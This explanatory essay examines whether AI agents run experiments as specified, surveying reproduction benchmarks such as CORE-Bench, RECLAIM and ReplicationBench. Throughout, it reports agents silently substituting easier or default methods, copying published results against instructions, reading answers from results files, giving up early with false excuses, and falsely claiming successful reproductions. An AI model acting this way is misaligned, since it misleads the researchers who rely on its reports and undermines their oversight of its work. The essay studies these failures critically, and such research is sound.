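# Can an AI system faithfully run experiments it does not understand?

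## What it means to run an experiment as specified

Researchers in machine learning, and increasingly in other sciences, give experiments to AI agents. An agent is a language model that acts over many steps by running code and using tools. It works inside software called a harness, which passes it files and carries out its commands. The researcher writes down what to do, and the agent works for minutes or days, then reports a result. The result serves its purpose only if the agent ran the experiment the researcher wrote down, but an agent can finish the job neatly even when it has run a different experiment.

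### An invented example

In an invented example, a researcher wants to know whether a probe can detect deception in a language model. The probe is a small classifier that takes the model's internal activations, the numbers the model computes between input and output, and labels them honest or deceptive. The researcher has 2,000 transcripts, 200 from each of ten scenario families. In one family the model sells a used car and may hide a fault; in another it files an expense claim and may invent the expense. Transcripts within a family share a template and differ in small details such as names and sums. The researcher tells an AI agent to train the probe on eight families and test it on the other two.

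The agent instead shuffles all 2,000 transcripts and puts 80% in the training set and 20% in the test set. This is the usual way to split data, and common software libraries do it in one line. The two sets have the sizes the researcher expects, 1,600 and 400. The probe scores 93% on this random split, but would have scored 71% on the family split. The agent reports 93% accuracy on held-out data without mentioning the change.

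The gap arises because, after the shuffle, each test transcript has about 160 relatives from its own family in the training set. Suppose the deceptive expense claims tend to mention a lost receipt. The probe can learn the pattern of activations that goes with lost receipts and classify most other expense claims correctly without learning anything about deception in general. That cue is missing from an unfamiliar family. So 93% estimates how well the probe does on new transcripts from familiar families, and 71% estimates how well it does on unfamiliar families. The researcher needs the second estimate because nobody can list in advance every situation in which a deployed model might deceive. Deception may also look different in different situations. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026) distinguishes 16 types of deception, and on synthetic test data, the probe built for a given type beat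 the baseline probe for 12 of them.

A drop of 22 points is similar to those seen in real experiments. In *Latent Undertow*, David, Fomin and LeVi (2026) trained probes on the activations of Llama-3.1-8B, a small open-weight model, to flag malicious prompts drawn from a mix of 29 public datasets. The probes were more than 99% accurate when the data was split randomly. When the researchers held out one whole dataset at a time, accuracy fell to between 77% and 81% across five probe designs. *Prompt Injection Detection using DeBERTa-v3* (2026) reports a similar drop for a classifier that reads the text itself, from 100% on a random split to 75.5% when most of the test attacks belonged to three types absent from training. The prompts in that dataset came from shared templates, as the invented transcripts do. This problem is a form of leakage, in which information about the test data reaches the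 model during training. *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science* (2022) describes leakage as a long-recognised leading cause of errors in applied machine learning.

### Specification, fidelity and deviation

The specification is the written account of the experiment the researcher wants, covering its method, data, comparisons, measures and limits. Fidelity is how closely the experiment actually run matches the specification, whatever its result. Any mismatch is a deviation. A substitution is a deviation in which another procedure replaces the specified one, as when the random split replaced the family split. An agent that trained on only 1,500 transcripts because another hundred files would not open would deviate without substituting anything. A default is the procedure a model chooses when it has no instructions to the contrary, usually a common one in its training data.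 The random split is a default, and the model in the example used it despite an explicit instruction.

A deviation is disclosed if the agent's report states it and silent if not. A comment in the code does not count as disclosure, because a researcher who reads only the report will not see it. The phrase "80/20 train–test split" does not count either if the researcher asked for a family split, because they will assume it describes one. A deviation can be silent whatever the agent's intent. The agent may have wanted a higher number, judged the two splits equivalent, or lost track of the instruction among forty others, but the researcher ends up with the same false belief.

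Suppose the data files lack family labels, so the agent cannot split by family as instructed. It can stop and ask where the labels are. It can change the procedure and say so, reporting that it used a random split and that the result does not measure performance on unfamiliar families. Or it can change the procedure without telling anyone. The agent has the same options when it could follow the instruction but thinks it mistaken, for instance because two test families seem too few. Stopping delays the work, perhaps by a whole night if the question comes up at two in the morning. A disclosed change causes less delay and still produces something usable, since 93% is a true and mildly informative figure if described correctly. An undisclosed change causes no delay, but it harms the researcher later, when they rely on the probe in a setting that resembles none of the ten families.

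Readers can't detect the change from the 93% figure, which is plausible for a probe and correct for the code the agent ran. Rerunning that code would give the same number, but wouldn't show whether the

computation was the one requested. Being suspicious of good results does not help much either, because a bad split can also lower accuracy. *Decomposition-Induced Context-Memory Conflict* (2026) describes probe data stored in pairs, with two versions of each example carrying opposite labels. A random split by row often put one version in the training set and its near-copy in the test set, and accuracy at one layer of the model was 24%, well below chance. Splitting by example gave 56%.

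A substitution might not change the result. Even if the random split had given 71%, the agent would not have tested the probe on new families. A faithful run can also give a misleading result, as it would if the researcher had mislabelled a tenth of the transcripts. An audit of fidelity therefore has to compare the specification with the code and the run log, which is the full record of the agent's messages, commands, code and outputs.

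### Three senses of "understand"

Whether an agent can run an experiment it does not understand depends on what "understanding" means, and the word has at least three meanings here. The first is knowing the procedure. Given family labels, the agent can write code that keeps each family on one side of the split. The second is knowing what each step is for. An agent that knows the family split is meant to measure performance in unfamiliar situations will notice if "expense claims" and "petty cash" are the same template under two names, and will keep them on the same side. The third is knowing the theory, which in this case means knowing why a model's activations might carry a trace of deception and under what conditions a simple classifier could detect it.

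In practice, someone can follow an experimental procedure without understanding its purpose. *KinyaMed* (2026) documents a text corpus whose first version had an evaluation split by family. No family appeared on both sides, and no evaluation row appeared word for word in training. Yet every one of the 114,321 evaluation rows contained a phrase that also occurred in training, and that phrase indicated the label. The project's manifest, a file of automatically computed facts about the dataset, recorded the overlap from the first commit, but nobody read that field. *Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning* (2026) shows a better grasp of purpose. The researchers trained probes on seven scenario types and tested them on an eighth, rotating through all eight. They also ran the Chinese and English versions of the data separately, so that a translation of a test scenario could not turn up in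 training. An instruction to hold out test scenarios does not mention translations, so thinking of this precaution requires knowing what the holdout is for.

It is reasonable to argue that running an experiment takes little understanding beyond the procedure. Much of science depends on people and machines that follow protocols. A technician can prepare samples correctly without being able to defend the hypothesis they will test. A thermal cycler, which copies DNA by heating and cooling samples, holds its programmed temperatures without containing any theory of DNA. On this view, if a researcher writes the experiment down completely, running it faithfully only takes care, and only the researcher needs to understand the theory. Experience with software lends this some support. The Decoder's *AI coding agents can modernize research software* summarises a field report from OpenAI and academic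 partners in which agents updated and sped up ageing scientific programs, while much of the work shifted from writing code to verifying results.

The comparison with instruments is imperfect, though, because an agent can nearly always find something else that runs. A thermal cycler has no other procedure to fall back on, so it stops with an error when it cannot reach a temperature. An agent's flexibility makes it useful, but also allows it to substitute another procedure without reporting the change. A technician is a closer comparison, but usually works near someone who designed the protocol and can answer questions about it.

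The best-known evidence that running an experiment takes more than anyone can write down comes from the sociologist Harry Collins. His study *The TEA Set* (1974) followed seven British laboratories that had built or were building the TEA laser, an atmospheric-pressure gas laser that a Canadian defence laboratory had announced in 1970. Although a considerable literature on the laser soon existed, nobody Collins spoke to had managed to build one from written sources alone, even with preprints and internal reports, and several had tried. Laboratories succeeded after visits and telephone calls to people with a working laser, or after someone moved between laboratories, as happened in four of the twelve transfers Collins mapped. Respondents twice described failed attempts to learn from someone who "had all the particulars" but had never built the laser.

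Copying the laser was hard partly because the successful builders did not know which details mattered. One experienced scientist saw that another laboratory's laser depended on the inductance of its transformer, which people at the time thought insignificant. The shape of the electrodes mattered less than the source laboratory had suggested. It supplied equations for the shape and left the impression that the machining had to be very precise, and one laboratory could not overcome the difficulties of making them. But another filed the shapes roughly from templates, and a third used lengths of aluminium banister rail, both with complete success. Theory did not settle such matters, since one builder admitted to having four theories of how the device worked, all contradicting each other. The builders had tacit knowledge, a skill that its owner cannot fully put into words. Collins (2001) later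 attributed part of the delay over a difficult measurement to the same cause, and cited studies that had found tacit knowledge at work in nuclear weapons development, biological procedures and veterinary surgery.

It is debatable how far this applies to agents. Some of what the British laboratories lacked was secret rather than tacit, because competing scientists answered visitors' questions truthfully but volunteered nothing. Collins also conceded that the thesis fits a new, experimental field unusually well. A probe experiment consists of code and data, which an agent can copy exactly, so fewer details like the transformer can go unnoticed, but some still can. For example, only a reader who knows what counts as one family can follow the instruction "split by scenario family". Collins held that even algebra rests on unstated rules of this kind.

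The agent is in a worse position than the laboratories that built TEA lasers, because it can fail without noticing. A laboratory that lacked the necessary knowledge got no beam, so it called people who had a working laser. One American group had an unusually detailed article, with scale drawings and part numbers, and still began by telephoning its authors to check that the tolerances were right. An agent that lacks the necessary knowledge still gets an accuracy figure, so no obvious failure prompts it to ask for help.

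### How much experimental work researchers delegate

The companies that build the models already delegate this kind of work routinely. OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026) estimates how often the company's agents complete research tasks without human intervention. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026), the rate for tasks that would take a person two to four hours rose from 23% in March to 46% in October 2026. For tasks of four to eight hours, it rose from 13% to 35%. The rate was 79% for monitoring training runs and 25% for writing the code that serves models to users. The median researcher used $2,400 of agent time a day at list prices. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) adds that agents ran for an average of 5.7 eight-hour workdays per researcher per day. OpenAI cautioned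 that researchers may have changed which tasks they delegate, so the rise could reflect better-chosen tasks as well as better agents.

Two months earlier, OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (2026) had announced an "automated research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. In the preceding six months, people had intervened at least once in more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks.

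Each intervention also gives someone a chance to notice a changed split, which nobody gets when the agent finishes alone. An agent can also count as successful in these tallies without having run the experiment as specified. For the September figures, an automated classifier judged whether agents had succeeded at what researchers requested. The agent in the probe example could well have passed, since it finished without help and returned a tidy result. Benchmarks in which agents redo published experiments come closer to measuring fidelity because they provide a description to compare the run against.

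## How often agents carry out specified machine-learning experiments

Benchmarks that use published papers as specifications test two overlapping skills. Reproduction means obtaining a published result again, with or without the authors' code. Reimplementation means writing the code for a published method from its description alone. Agents succeed less often when they have to build more of the experiment themselves. They can now rerun working code almost every time, but in the most detailed recent test the best agent reproduced only 15% of the papers that came without code.

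The rates also depend on what the graders check. Some check only that the agent reports the right number, which it can sometimes do without running the right experiment. Others read the code and logs to check the method as well.

### Rerunning released code

In the hardest version of CORE-Bench, a 2024 benchmark, an agent receives a paper's code, data and README file and must install the software, run the code and answer questions about the output. The papers come from computer science, medicine and the social sciences. The supplied code already contains the method, and graders only check the agent's answers against known ones. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) reports that the top score on these tasks was 21% in 2024 and that a late-2025 model reached 78%, after which the maintainers called the benchmark solved.

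Nadgir, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Life After Benchmark Saturation*, then examined the agents' logs and found that agents sometimes got the right answer without completing the run. Twenty tasks allowed shortcuts, such as reading the answer from a results file already in the repository. The researchers also found 15 errors in the tasks themselves, including wrong reference answers. They repaired or removed the faulty tasks and added ten new ones, for a total of 39. The best agent solved all 39 and the next four solved 38 each. On 19 further tasks, mostly from engineering and physics, twelve agents scored between 84% and 100%.

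Someone who has working code and data can therefore expect an agent to rerun them correctly, provided the harness suits the model. GPT-5.4 solved 95% of the 39 tasks in Codex CLI, OpenAI's command-line harness, but 51% in another harness, CORE-Agent. The most common cause of failure, in 18 of 56 cases, was computing the wrong quantity. In repeated runs of five agents, no agent's stated confidence distinguished right answers from wrong ones better than chance. Their confidence averaged 32%, although 93% of their answers were correct.

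### Filling in missing functions

A researcher who delegates a new experiment usually has some of the code but not all of it. *From Reproduction to Replication* (Kim, Wilf et al., 2025) imitates this situation with a benchmark called AutoExperiment. Kim, Wilf and colleagues took the code of four machine-learning papers and blanked out 85 functions essential to the experiments, averaging 26 lines each. The agent receives the incomplete code, the command that runs the experiment, and the paper with its numerical results removed. It writes the missing functions, runs the experiment and reports the results. It passes only if every result is within 5% of what the original code produces.

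Like CORE-Bench, this tests whether the numbers match, but it gives better evidence about the method because a wrong function is unlikely to match every result by luck. Each task has about six results to match when one function is missing, and more when several are.

The best agent, running on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, passed 36.5% of tasks with one function missing and 9.6% with two. With five missing, most models passed almost none. Compounding errors explain most of this fall. An agent with an independent 36.5% chance of getting each function right would get two right 13% of the time and five right less than 1% of the time. The models date from early 2025 and later ones are much stronger, but errors still compound. An agent that writes 95% of functions correctly would complete a ten-function experiment only 60% of the time.

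The agents' first attempts crashed 69% of the time. After debugging, 29% of runs recovered and finished without errors, but only 19% also gave the right results. About one run in ten therefore finished cleanly but gave wrong results. Kim and colleagues also found that agents could often fill in a single missing function without seeing the paper, presumably because the surrounding code gave enough clues. Access to the paper mattered more as more functions were removed, so tasks with more missing functions better test whether an agent can follow a written description.

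### Working from the paper alone

PaperBench, released in 2025, withheld the authors' code altogether. Agents read one of 20 papers from ICML 2024, a leading machine-learning conference, wrote a codebase from scratch and ran it. A language model graded both method and results, with partial credit, against a detailed rubric that the papers' authors had helped to write. The best agent in the original tests earned 21% on average, and machine-learning PhDs who attempted some of the papers did better. This comparison is out of date because the agents of early 2025 are now several generations old.

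A partial-credit score is a poor guide to whether an agent will complete an experiment. *PAPERBENCHX* (Wu, Tu and colleagues, 2026) tested ten agent configurations on 93 tasks from 12 research areas. The best configuration earned 59% of the available credit but fully reproduced 14% of the tasks. For 71 tasks, no configuration achieved a full reproduction. Agents often built plausible models and ran the simulations, but they were weakest at validation.

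A much larger exercise in 2026 produced a similar figure for complete reproductions. Abid's *What We Learned by Reproducing 2,200 papers from ICML* describes a 19-day event in which 1,221 participants used coding agents to try to reproduce 2,226 papers from that year's conference. The organisers' instructions, in Hugging Face's *Reproducing ICML 2026*, required agents to attempt an independent reproduction even if a paper had no code, data or trained model available. Automated judging confirmed at least one claim in 51% of papers and every claim in 266, or 12%. Separate teams got conflicting results on 242 papers. These figures are not controlled success rates, because participants could choose and steer their runs, but the conflicts show how much a result can depend on the particular attempt.

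### RECLAIM

*RECLAIM* (Salunkhe, Ding and colleagues, September 2026) is the most informative test for someone deciding whether to delegate. It covers 100 papers from NeurIPS 2025, another leading conference, and sorts them by what their authors released. For 34 "Run" papers, the code, data and trained weights are all available. For 33 "Retrain" papers, the weights are missing, so the agent must train the model. For 33 "Reimplement" papers, there is no code, so the agent must write it.

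For each paper, the researchers chose one result in advance as the target, usually from the configuration that needed the least compute while supporting the paper's central claim. One target was 79.42% accuracy on a set of satellite images. If the target was a single value, the agent had to come within the tolerance stated in the paper, or within 5% if there was none. Other targets required the agent to beat a baseline or clear a threshold. Each run had up to 300 rounds of tool use and a GPU-time limit scaled to the experiment.

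RECLAIM scores both the number and the method. An auditor, the language model Claude Sonnet 5, traced each reported number to the command that produced it and compared the experiment with the fixed configuration. A number copied from the paper or produced by a substitute method scored zero. Human graders who had not seen the auditor's verdicts largely agreed with them.

Four agents attempted each paper once, making 400 agent–paper pairs. The auditor confirmed 73 reproductions.

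| Agent | Run | Retrain | Reimplement |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 41% | 27% | 12% |
| Muse Spark 1.2 | 26% | 27% | 15% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 15% | 18% | 6% |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 9% | 15% | 6% |
| All four | 23% | 22% | 10% |

The rates in the Run column are lower than those on CORE-Bench, where agents also had the authors' code. CORE-Bench contains only code that its makers had already run, and its questions specify which output to report. In RECLAIM, the agent must work out which experiment the target refers to and get the code working on an unfamiliar computer cluster. The RECLAIM agents were also weaker than the best ones in the CORE-Bench study.

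### How the failed runs went wrong

A faithful run can miss the published number, so the reproduction rate differs from the rate of faithful runs. Salunkhe and colleagues had a language model read each log and assign one main outcome to most runs. In 76 runs, the agent carried out the right experiment but got a result outside the tolerance. Adding the 72 runs labelled as reproduced gives 148 faithful runs out of 400, or 37%, about twice the reproduction rate. By the same count, DeepSeek-V4-Flash ran the experiment faithfully for 53 of its 100 papers and MiniMax-M2.7 for 17. These figures are rough because some of the 76 misses may come from small undetected errors.

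In 46 of the other runs the agent ran the wrong experiment, and in 38 it measured the wrong released item, such as a different trained model or dataset. Together these outnumber the confirmed reproductions, although the auditor accepted one of the 38 as a success. The most common agent error, found in 63 runs, was writing its own version of the method without checking any part of it against the paper's numbers. Of these 63 runs, 38 were on Reimplement papers. In nine runs the agent produced a number that missed the target, then reported a better one it had found in the authors' files. Most of the remaining failures produced no valid result.

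The two stronger agents made some of these errors less often than the two weaker ones, but not all of them. They left their own code unchecked in 20 runs, compared with 43 for the weaker agents, and ran the wrong experiment 19 times, compared with 27. But they measured the wrong released item 21 times, compared with 17 for the weaker agents.

Lack of computing time explains few of the failures. Failed attempts used 29% of their GPU budget on average. For the most expensive papers, agents used about 6% of the time available and reproduced one result in 48 attempts. In one run, MiniMax-M2.7 reached 39% accuracy against a published 46%, considered another experiment that would have taken about two GPU-hours, and stopped with 31 of its 32 hours left. It reported the shortfall accurately. A run cost $12 on average, but each confirmed reproduction cost $66 when failed runs are included.

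The agents' reports of which runs had worked were unreliable. They claimed 128 reproductions, and at least 55 of those claims were false. MiniMax-M2.7 claimed 43, but the auditor confirmed only 10 of its runs. DeepSeek-V4-Flash underclaimed, reporting 19 reproductions when the auditor confirmed 27. A researcher therefore could not correct for these errors by discounting every agent's claims by the same amount.

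### An agent that chose the easier experiment

One of the wrong experiments concerned a paper on interpretability, the study of how models compute their answers. The paper, *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2025), is about methods for finding a circuit, the small set of connections inside a model that carries out a given task. The usual approach is to disrupt connections and see whether the output changes. This fails when two routes can each do the same job alone. Disrupting one changes nothing because the other still works, so both can appear unimportant.

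Chen and colleagues added the opposite test, in which they start with a disrupted model and restore connections. Restoring either route brings back the answer, so this test detects both. They claim that combining the two tests finds more complete circuits. They measure completeness by removing the circuit and seeing how much worse the model does at the task.

They applied the combination to three existing methods. ACDC tests connections one after another. EAP estimates the importance of every connection at once from gradients, which measure how the output responds to small changes. EdgePruning learns which connections to keep. These differences matter when there are duplicate routes. Once ACDC has removed one route, the other becomes essential, so ACDC keeps it. EdgePruning also tends to find one of the two. EAP misses both because it scores each connection with all the others intact, so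 the combination improves EAP the most.

RECLAIM's target used one of the methods compared in this study. In its sixth round, before writing any code, DeepSeek-V4-Flash chose a different one, EAP. It noted that EAP showed the largest gap and was "the cleanest to implement", since it needs no repeated search. No code had been released for either method. The agent never measured the target method and reported the EAP result in its place.

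The replacement was easier to build and more likely to support the paper's claim. An improvement in EAP would show that the combination helps a method that misses both routes, but not how much it helps a method that already finds one. A reader who saw only that the combined approach performed better would not know that the agent had tested the most favourable case.

In another run, Muse Spark 1.2 had to train a compressed image classifier using an unusual form of momentum, a rule for updating a model's weights. Its version of the published rule reached about 12% accuracy after two passes through the data, barely above chance for ten classes. The standard optimiser in PyTorch, a common software library, reached 83%. The agent switched to the standard optimiser, got 89% against a target of 79%, and reported a successful reproduction. The auditor found that it had in effect run the baseline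 that the paper argues against.

### What the RECLAIM rates leave open

For each target, the agents received the metric, the value and a short description of its scope, and had to work out the rest of the configuration from the paper. This means RECLAIM partly tests how well agents can infer a configuration. In the probe example, the researcher told the agent which split to use, but a RECLAIM agent would have had to find it in the paper. Some wrong experiments therefore come from misreading the paper, and a researcher who supplies the full configuration should see fewer of these errors.

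The circuit example is open to dispute because the task instructions told agents to run "the single cheapest experiment that tests the claim", and EAP was a reasonable candidate. However, Salunkhe and colleagues apply the label "wrong experiment" when an agent names the intended arm in its log and then picks another, which suggests a deliberate choice. The agent is harder to blame in another case, where DeepSeek-V4-Flash evaluated the released model from an object detection paper and obtained exactly the published score of 46.3%. The run counted as a wrong experiment because the target described training the model from scratch, although agents were instructed to evaluate a released model instead of retraining when that evaluation was the headline result.

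The rates are also imprecise, because each agent tried each paper once. The best Run rate, 14 of 34 papers, is compatible with a true rate from about 26% to 58%, and the best Reimplement rate, 5 of 33, with one from about 7% to 31%. Agents may also have seen some of the released code during training, which would raise the Run and Retrain rates.

RECLAIM did not test any Claude, GPT or Gemini models because of the cost. Its results therefore probably understate what the strongest agents of late 2026 can do, though nobody has measured by how much. Even a perfect agent might not score 100%, since some papers omit essential details or contain errors. Salunkhe and colleagues cite a long-running human effort that reproduced 162 of 255 papers (64%) without using the original code.

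### More favourable results

Agents have done much better under a stricter workflow. Hans and Bilionis (2026), in *Coding-agents can replicate scientific machine learning papers*, ran a coding agent twelve times on four papers about learning physical laws from data. The agent could not use the papers' original code. It first listed every computational claim it had to reproduce. Each claim then needed a generated result, a record of the run, a link to the code and the relevant passage of the paper, a comparison with the published result, and a place in the final report. Separate software checked these items and marked the job complete only when every claim had all of them. All twelve runs finished and matched all 158 listed claims.

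Hans and Bilionis introduced these checks because agents given plain prompts often stopped after part of the paper or lost track of which claim came next. Some counted figures copied from the paper, or results from a substitute method, as successful replications.

The 158 matches are not comparable with RECLAIM's 73, however, because the agent wrote the list of claims and chose the rule for judging each one. Different runs on the same paper divided it into different claims and varied in how close they came to its numbers. The software could check that evidence existed and met the chosen rule, but not whether a demanding expert would have chosen the same rule. The papers, published between 2016 and 2023, also include some of the best-known methods in the field, which have many public implementations. The study shows that an agent can complete a reimplementation when it has to keep evidence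 for every claim, but not how likely an agent is to run an unfamiliar experiment in the way someone else specified.

Training may also help. In *Training AI Scientists to Replicate Research*, Falck, Sabri and colleagues (2026) trained Faraday, a relatively small model that directs a larger coding agent based on GPT-5.5. They started from Qwen3.6-27B, the model behind one of RECLAIM's weaker agents, and used reinforcement learning to reward better replications. Each task was to recreate one figure from a paper within an hour, using a seventh of a GPU and without seeing the original figure. Few of the larger experiments fit within these limits, so the instructions let the agent scale them down as faithfully as possible.

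A language-model judge scored the look of the figure, support for the paper's claim, whether the code implemented the described experiment, use of the computing budget, and scientific integrity. Faraday scored higher than both Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 on 73% of the machine-learning tasks, which it had trained on, and on 60% of tasks from other sciences, which it had not seen. On the unseen tasks, it led Claude by an average of 6% and GPT-5.5 by an average of 8%.

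These scores are relative, so they don't measure the proportion of experiments that Faraday ran faithfully. Faraday only matched Claude on implementation and integrity, the two criteria closest to fidelity. Its advantage came from running more of each experiment and supporting the claims better. The judge's rankings agreed only weakly with those of human experts, though the experts agreed only modestly with one another.

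The individual runs are more revealing because they show frontier models of the kind missing from RECLAIM substituting other methods for the specified ones. One task concerned Voyager, an agent that plays Minecraft and learns reusable skills as it explores. The figure shows whether those skills help with new tasks. The best Claude run supplied a ready-made skill library that included solutions to the new tasks, so it never tested the learning. In another task, a neural network had to learn to produce regular pulses. GPT-5.5 steered the network towards the answer through its starting weights and extra training objectives, then selected a favourable checkpoint (a saved version of the model). When Faraday's own coding agent tried to build the network by hand instead of training it, Faraday stopped the agent and found a training procedure that worked. Falck and colleagues chose these examples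 from the tasks where Faraday's lead was largest, so they show that such substitutions happen but not how often.

Improving the instructions helped less. The researchers had Claude Opus 4.8 rewrite GPT-5.5's prompt 24 times using the judge's feedback. The final prompt listed specific errors from earlier runs, but GPT-5.5 scored little better with it.

### What the successful runs did differently

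According to the logs, agents ran the authors' own main script instead of writing a new one in 58 of RECLAIM's 73 successful runs, compared with 160 of its 299 failed runs. Part of this gap is inevitable because Reimplement papers have no such script. But only 60 of the successes involved papers with released code, so nearly every agent that succeeded on those papers ran the authors' script. Small trial runs were a common precaution but made less difference, appearing in 62% of successes and 49% of failures.

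The authors' code still needed checking because it did not always carry out the published method. In one repository, a training option called LNS was meant to switch on the technique the paper was about. The program converted the option's name to lower case and compared it with the upper-case name, so the two never matched, and anyone who ran the script as released would have trained the ordinary model. DeepSeek-V4-Flash found the fault by comparing the code with an earlier version in the paper's supplement. It corrected the comparison and confirmed that the two settings now gave different outputs before using any GPU time for training. It obtained a result within the tolerance and disclosed the change in its report.

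Successful agents treated their own code in the same way. When they had to rebuild part of a method, they first tested it against a result reported in the paper. In one failed run, MiniMax-M2.7 ignored such a test while reimplementing an image classifier with a published accuracy of 65.9%. The paper also reported 61.4% for a simpler baseline, but the agent's version of that baseline reached only 54.2%, which meant that something basic was wrong before the agent added the new method. The agent recorded both baseline accuracies, kept building on the faulty code, and finished at 40.8%.

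## Computational experiments in less familiar sciences

When a machine-learning paper leaves something out, an agent can often fill the gap with the usual choice, because its training data covers machine learning well. Specialists in other fields also have usual choices but may not write them down. An economics paper may report a test statistic without naming the version, since its readers will know which one the standard software produces. An agent that lacks this knowledge may run a different analysis without noticing.

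Agents did badly on astrophysics papers in 2025 and much better on economics and political science papers in 2026. When scientists, mostly from US national laboratories, gave agents new research to carry out, most of the resulting papers misreported the work.

### Astrophysics

In *ReplicationBench*, Ye, Yuan and colleagues (2025) asked agents to redo the analyses in 20 peer-reviewed astrophysics papers. There were 111 tasks, most of them written by an author of the paper, and each required one or more numbers as the answer. The agent received instructions, the data, and the paper with its key results blanked out. An easy task was to count the stars in a catalogue that met four stated criteria. One of the hardest, which would take an expert weeks, was to build the gravity solver of a cosmological simulation from its description and measure its error. The agent earned credit for a task only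 if every number fell within a tolerance set by the authors.

Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the highest average score of the seven models, 22%, and o4-mini had the lowest, 14%. Claude completed 88% of the tasks, so most of its finished work gave wrong numbers. Counting only its best attempts raised its score to 39%, so it could sometimes do tasks that it usually failed. All seven models date from 2025, and current ones would probably score higher.

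The reasons the agents failed may stay relevant after their scores are out of date. Ye and colleagues had the papers' authors and other astrophysicists read the agents' logs. Agents often left out steps that required specialist knowledge. They also deliberately simplified the central method, even when the instructions gave the complete procedure. The experts could spot these changes, but Ye and colleagues warn that non-experts might not. Agents also gave up early, wrongly blaming a lack of computing power or calling the task impossible. The median o3 run took five minutes of the six hours allowed.

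One of the annotated runs concerns gas in galaxies. Each line in a galaxy's spectrum can have a narrow part and a broad part, which come from different gas, and the paper is about the gas behind the broad part. Claude 3.7 Sonnet first separated the two parts more or less correctly. The next task explicitly told it to use that separation, but it wrote new code that fitted a single curve to each line and recorded that there was no broad part. A reader of the output would think the agent had looked for a broad part and found none. In a later task, the agent calculated how fast the gas was flowing out using the brightness and speed from the broad part but the density and dust correction from the single-curve fits, so the result did not describe any actual body of gas.

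In another run, o3 had to compare models of increasing complexity by their Bayesian evidence, a score that rewards a close fit and penalises unnecessary parameters. The paper derives its own equation for the evidence and prints it in full. The agent used a different one:

−½ *N* ln(RSS/*N*) − ½ *M* ln *N*

Here *N* is the number of data points, *M* is the number of parameters and RSS is the sum of the squared errors. This is the Bayesian information criterion, a textbook approximation, and the agent's code called it by its initials. The resulting curve had roughly the right shape but peaked in the wrong place. The expert who checked the run thought it had captured the spirit of the task. The agent switched from the printed equation to what looks like a default, though the log excerpt doesn't show why.

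Ten of the papers' authors also rated runs by three of the models. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 4.3 out of 5 for understanding what the task required and 3.4 for carrying it out. The other two models also scored higher for understanding than for execution, by smaller margins. Agents evidently did not always follow the procedure even when they knew the aim of the experiment.

Few of the correct answers could have come from memory, because no model got more than 9% right when Ye and colleagues removed the tools for running code and made the models guess. Copying was a bigger risk. In a trial that left the published results in the paper, Claude 3.7 Sonnet copied them against its instructions, which raised its score from 19% to 46%.

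### Economics and political science

Kohler, Zollikofer and colleagues (2026), in *Read the Paper, Write the Code*, obtained much better results with 48 papers from economics and political science journals. Human checkers had already confirmed that each paper's results could be reproduced with its original code. A language model wrote a description of each paper's methods, leaving out the results. The agent received this description, the original data and empty copies of the tables, and wrote a Python script to fill in each table. It never saw the paper or its code. None of the original analyses used Python, so an agent that remembered the code would still have had to translate it.

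About a third of the numbers in the tables were regression coefficients, the most common type, which estimate how an outcome changes with one variable when the others stay fixed. The best of the seven combinations of model and harness, GPT-5.4 in the open-source harness OpenCode, got the sign of the coefficient right 91% of the time. The worst combination scored 75%, and always guessing "positive" would have scored 68%. More than 80% of the best combination's coefficients also fell within the original 95% confidence interval.

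That interval is a lenient test of fidelity, because an agent could leave out a control variable, and so run a different regression, and still get a coefficient inside the interval. On the stricter test of an exact match after rounding, the strongest agents matched just over 40% of coefficients. All these figures exclude coefficients that the agent failed to produce, which made up 14% of the total for the best agent.

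Results also varied between repeated runs. Kohler and colleagues had two agents analyse 20 of the papers three times each. The overall grade for a table rarely moved by more than one step on a scale from A to E. But 25% to 32% of the pairs of individual coefficients from different runs by the same agent differed by more than 1.96 of the original standard errors, the half-width of the confidence interval. The same agent, given the same description, therefore often ran a materially different analysis.

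To find out why results differed from the published ones, Kohler and colleagues had a language model compare the agents' code with the original authors' code. It attributed the largest share of discrepancies to papers that described their code incompletely or incorrectly, and the second largest to mistakes by the agents. These shares are rough, because human checkers confirmed 49 of 53 discrepancies but only 33 of 49 explanations.

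The gaps in the papers were often small. One paper did not say how its data coded political parties. Claude Code assumed that 100 meant Democrats, while GPT-5.4 in OpenCode correctly assumed 200. Another paper reported an F-statistic, a measure of how well a set of variables predicts another, without saying which kind. Claude Code used its Python library's default version. GPT-5.4 reconstructed the Kleibergen–Paap version, which the paper's Stata command had produced. An economist who knew that command could probably have guessed this unwritten convention.

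The agents' good results do not seem to come from remembering the papers. Kohler and colleagues tested agents on ten further papers from the *Economic Journal*, five published before the models' training data ended in August 2025 and five after. Two agents did slightly better on the newer papers. With five papers in each group, the test could only have detected a large effect.

A more likely explanation is that regression is one of the most widely documented procedures in any science, so an agent will have seen it many times even if the subject of an economics paper is obscure. These results are therefore better evidence of how agents handle unfamiliar data than of how they handle unfamiliar experiments.

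*ReplicatorBench* (Nguyen, Soós and colleagues, 2026) sets a harder task in the social sciences, in which the agent tests a published claim on new data. The benchmark contains 39 claims that human teams had already retested. The agent has to search for suitable data, plan the analysis, run it and decide whether the claim holds up. Among the 19 studies whose data was online, GPT-5 found at least one of the human team's data sources in 12 and all of them in three. The benchmark supplied the data for the later stages, so a failed search did not affect them.

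GPT-5 and o3 both scored 95 out of 100 for executing the analysis. This score covers ten checkpoints, such as setting up the software, fixing crashes and documenting outputs, so an agent can score well while running the wrong analysis. The final verdicts were less reliable. GPT-5 agreed with the human team on 30 of the 39 claims and o3 on 26, while random guessing would get about half right. In a separate comparison, translating the human team's code into Python helped more runs finish but did not reliably improve the verdicts, because translation errors could change the numbers. Nguyen and colleagues list "implementing a different procedure" among the errors they looked for in failed runs.

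### New research set by scientists

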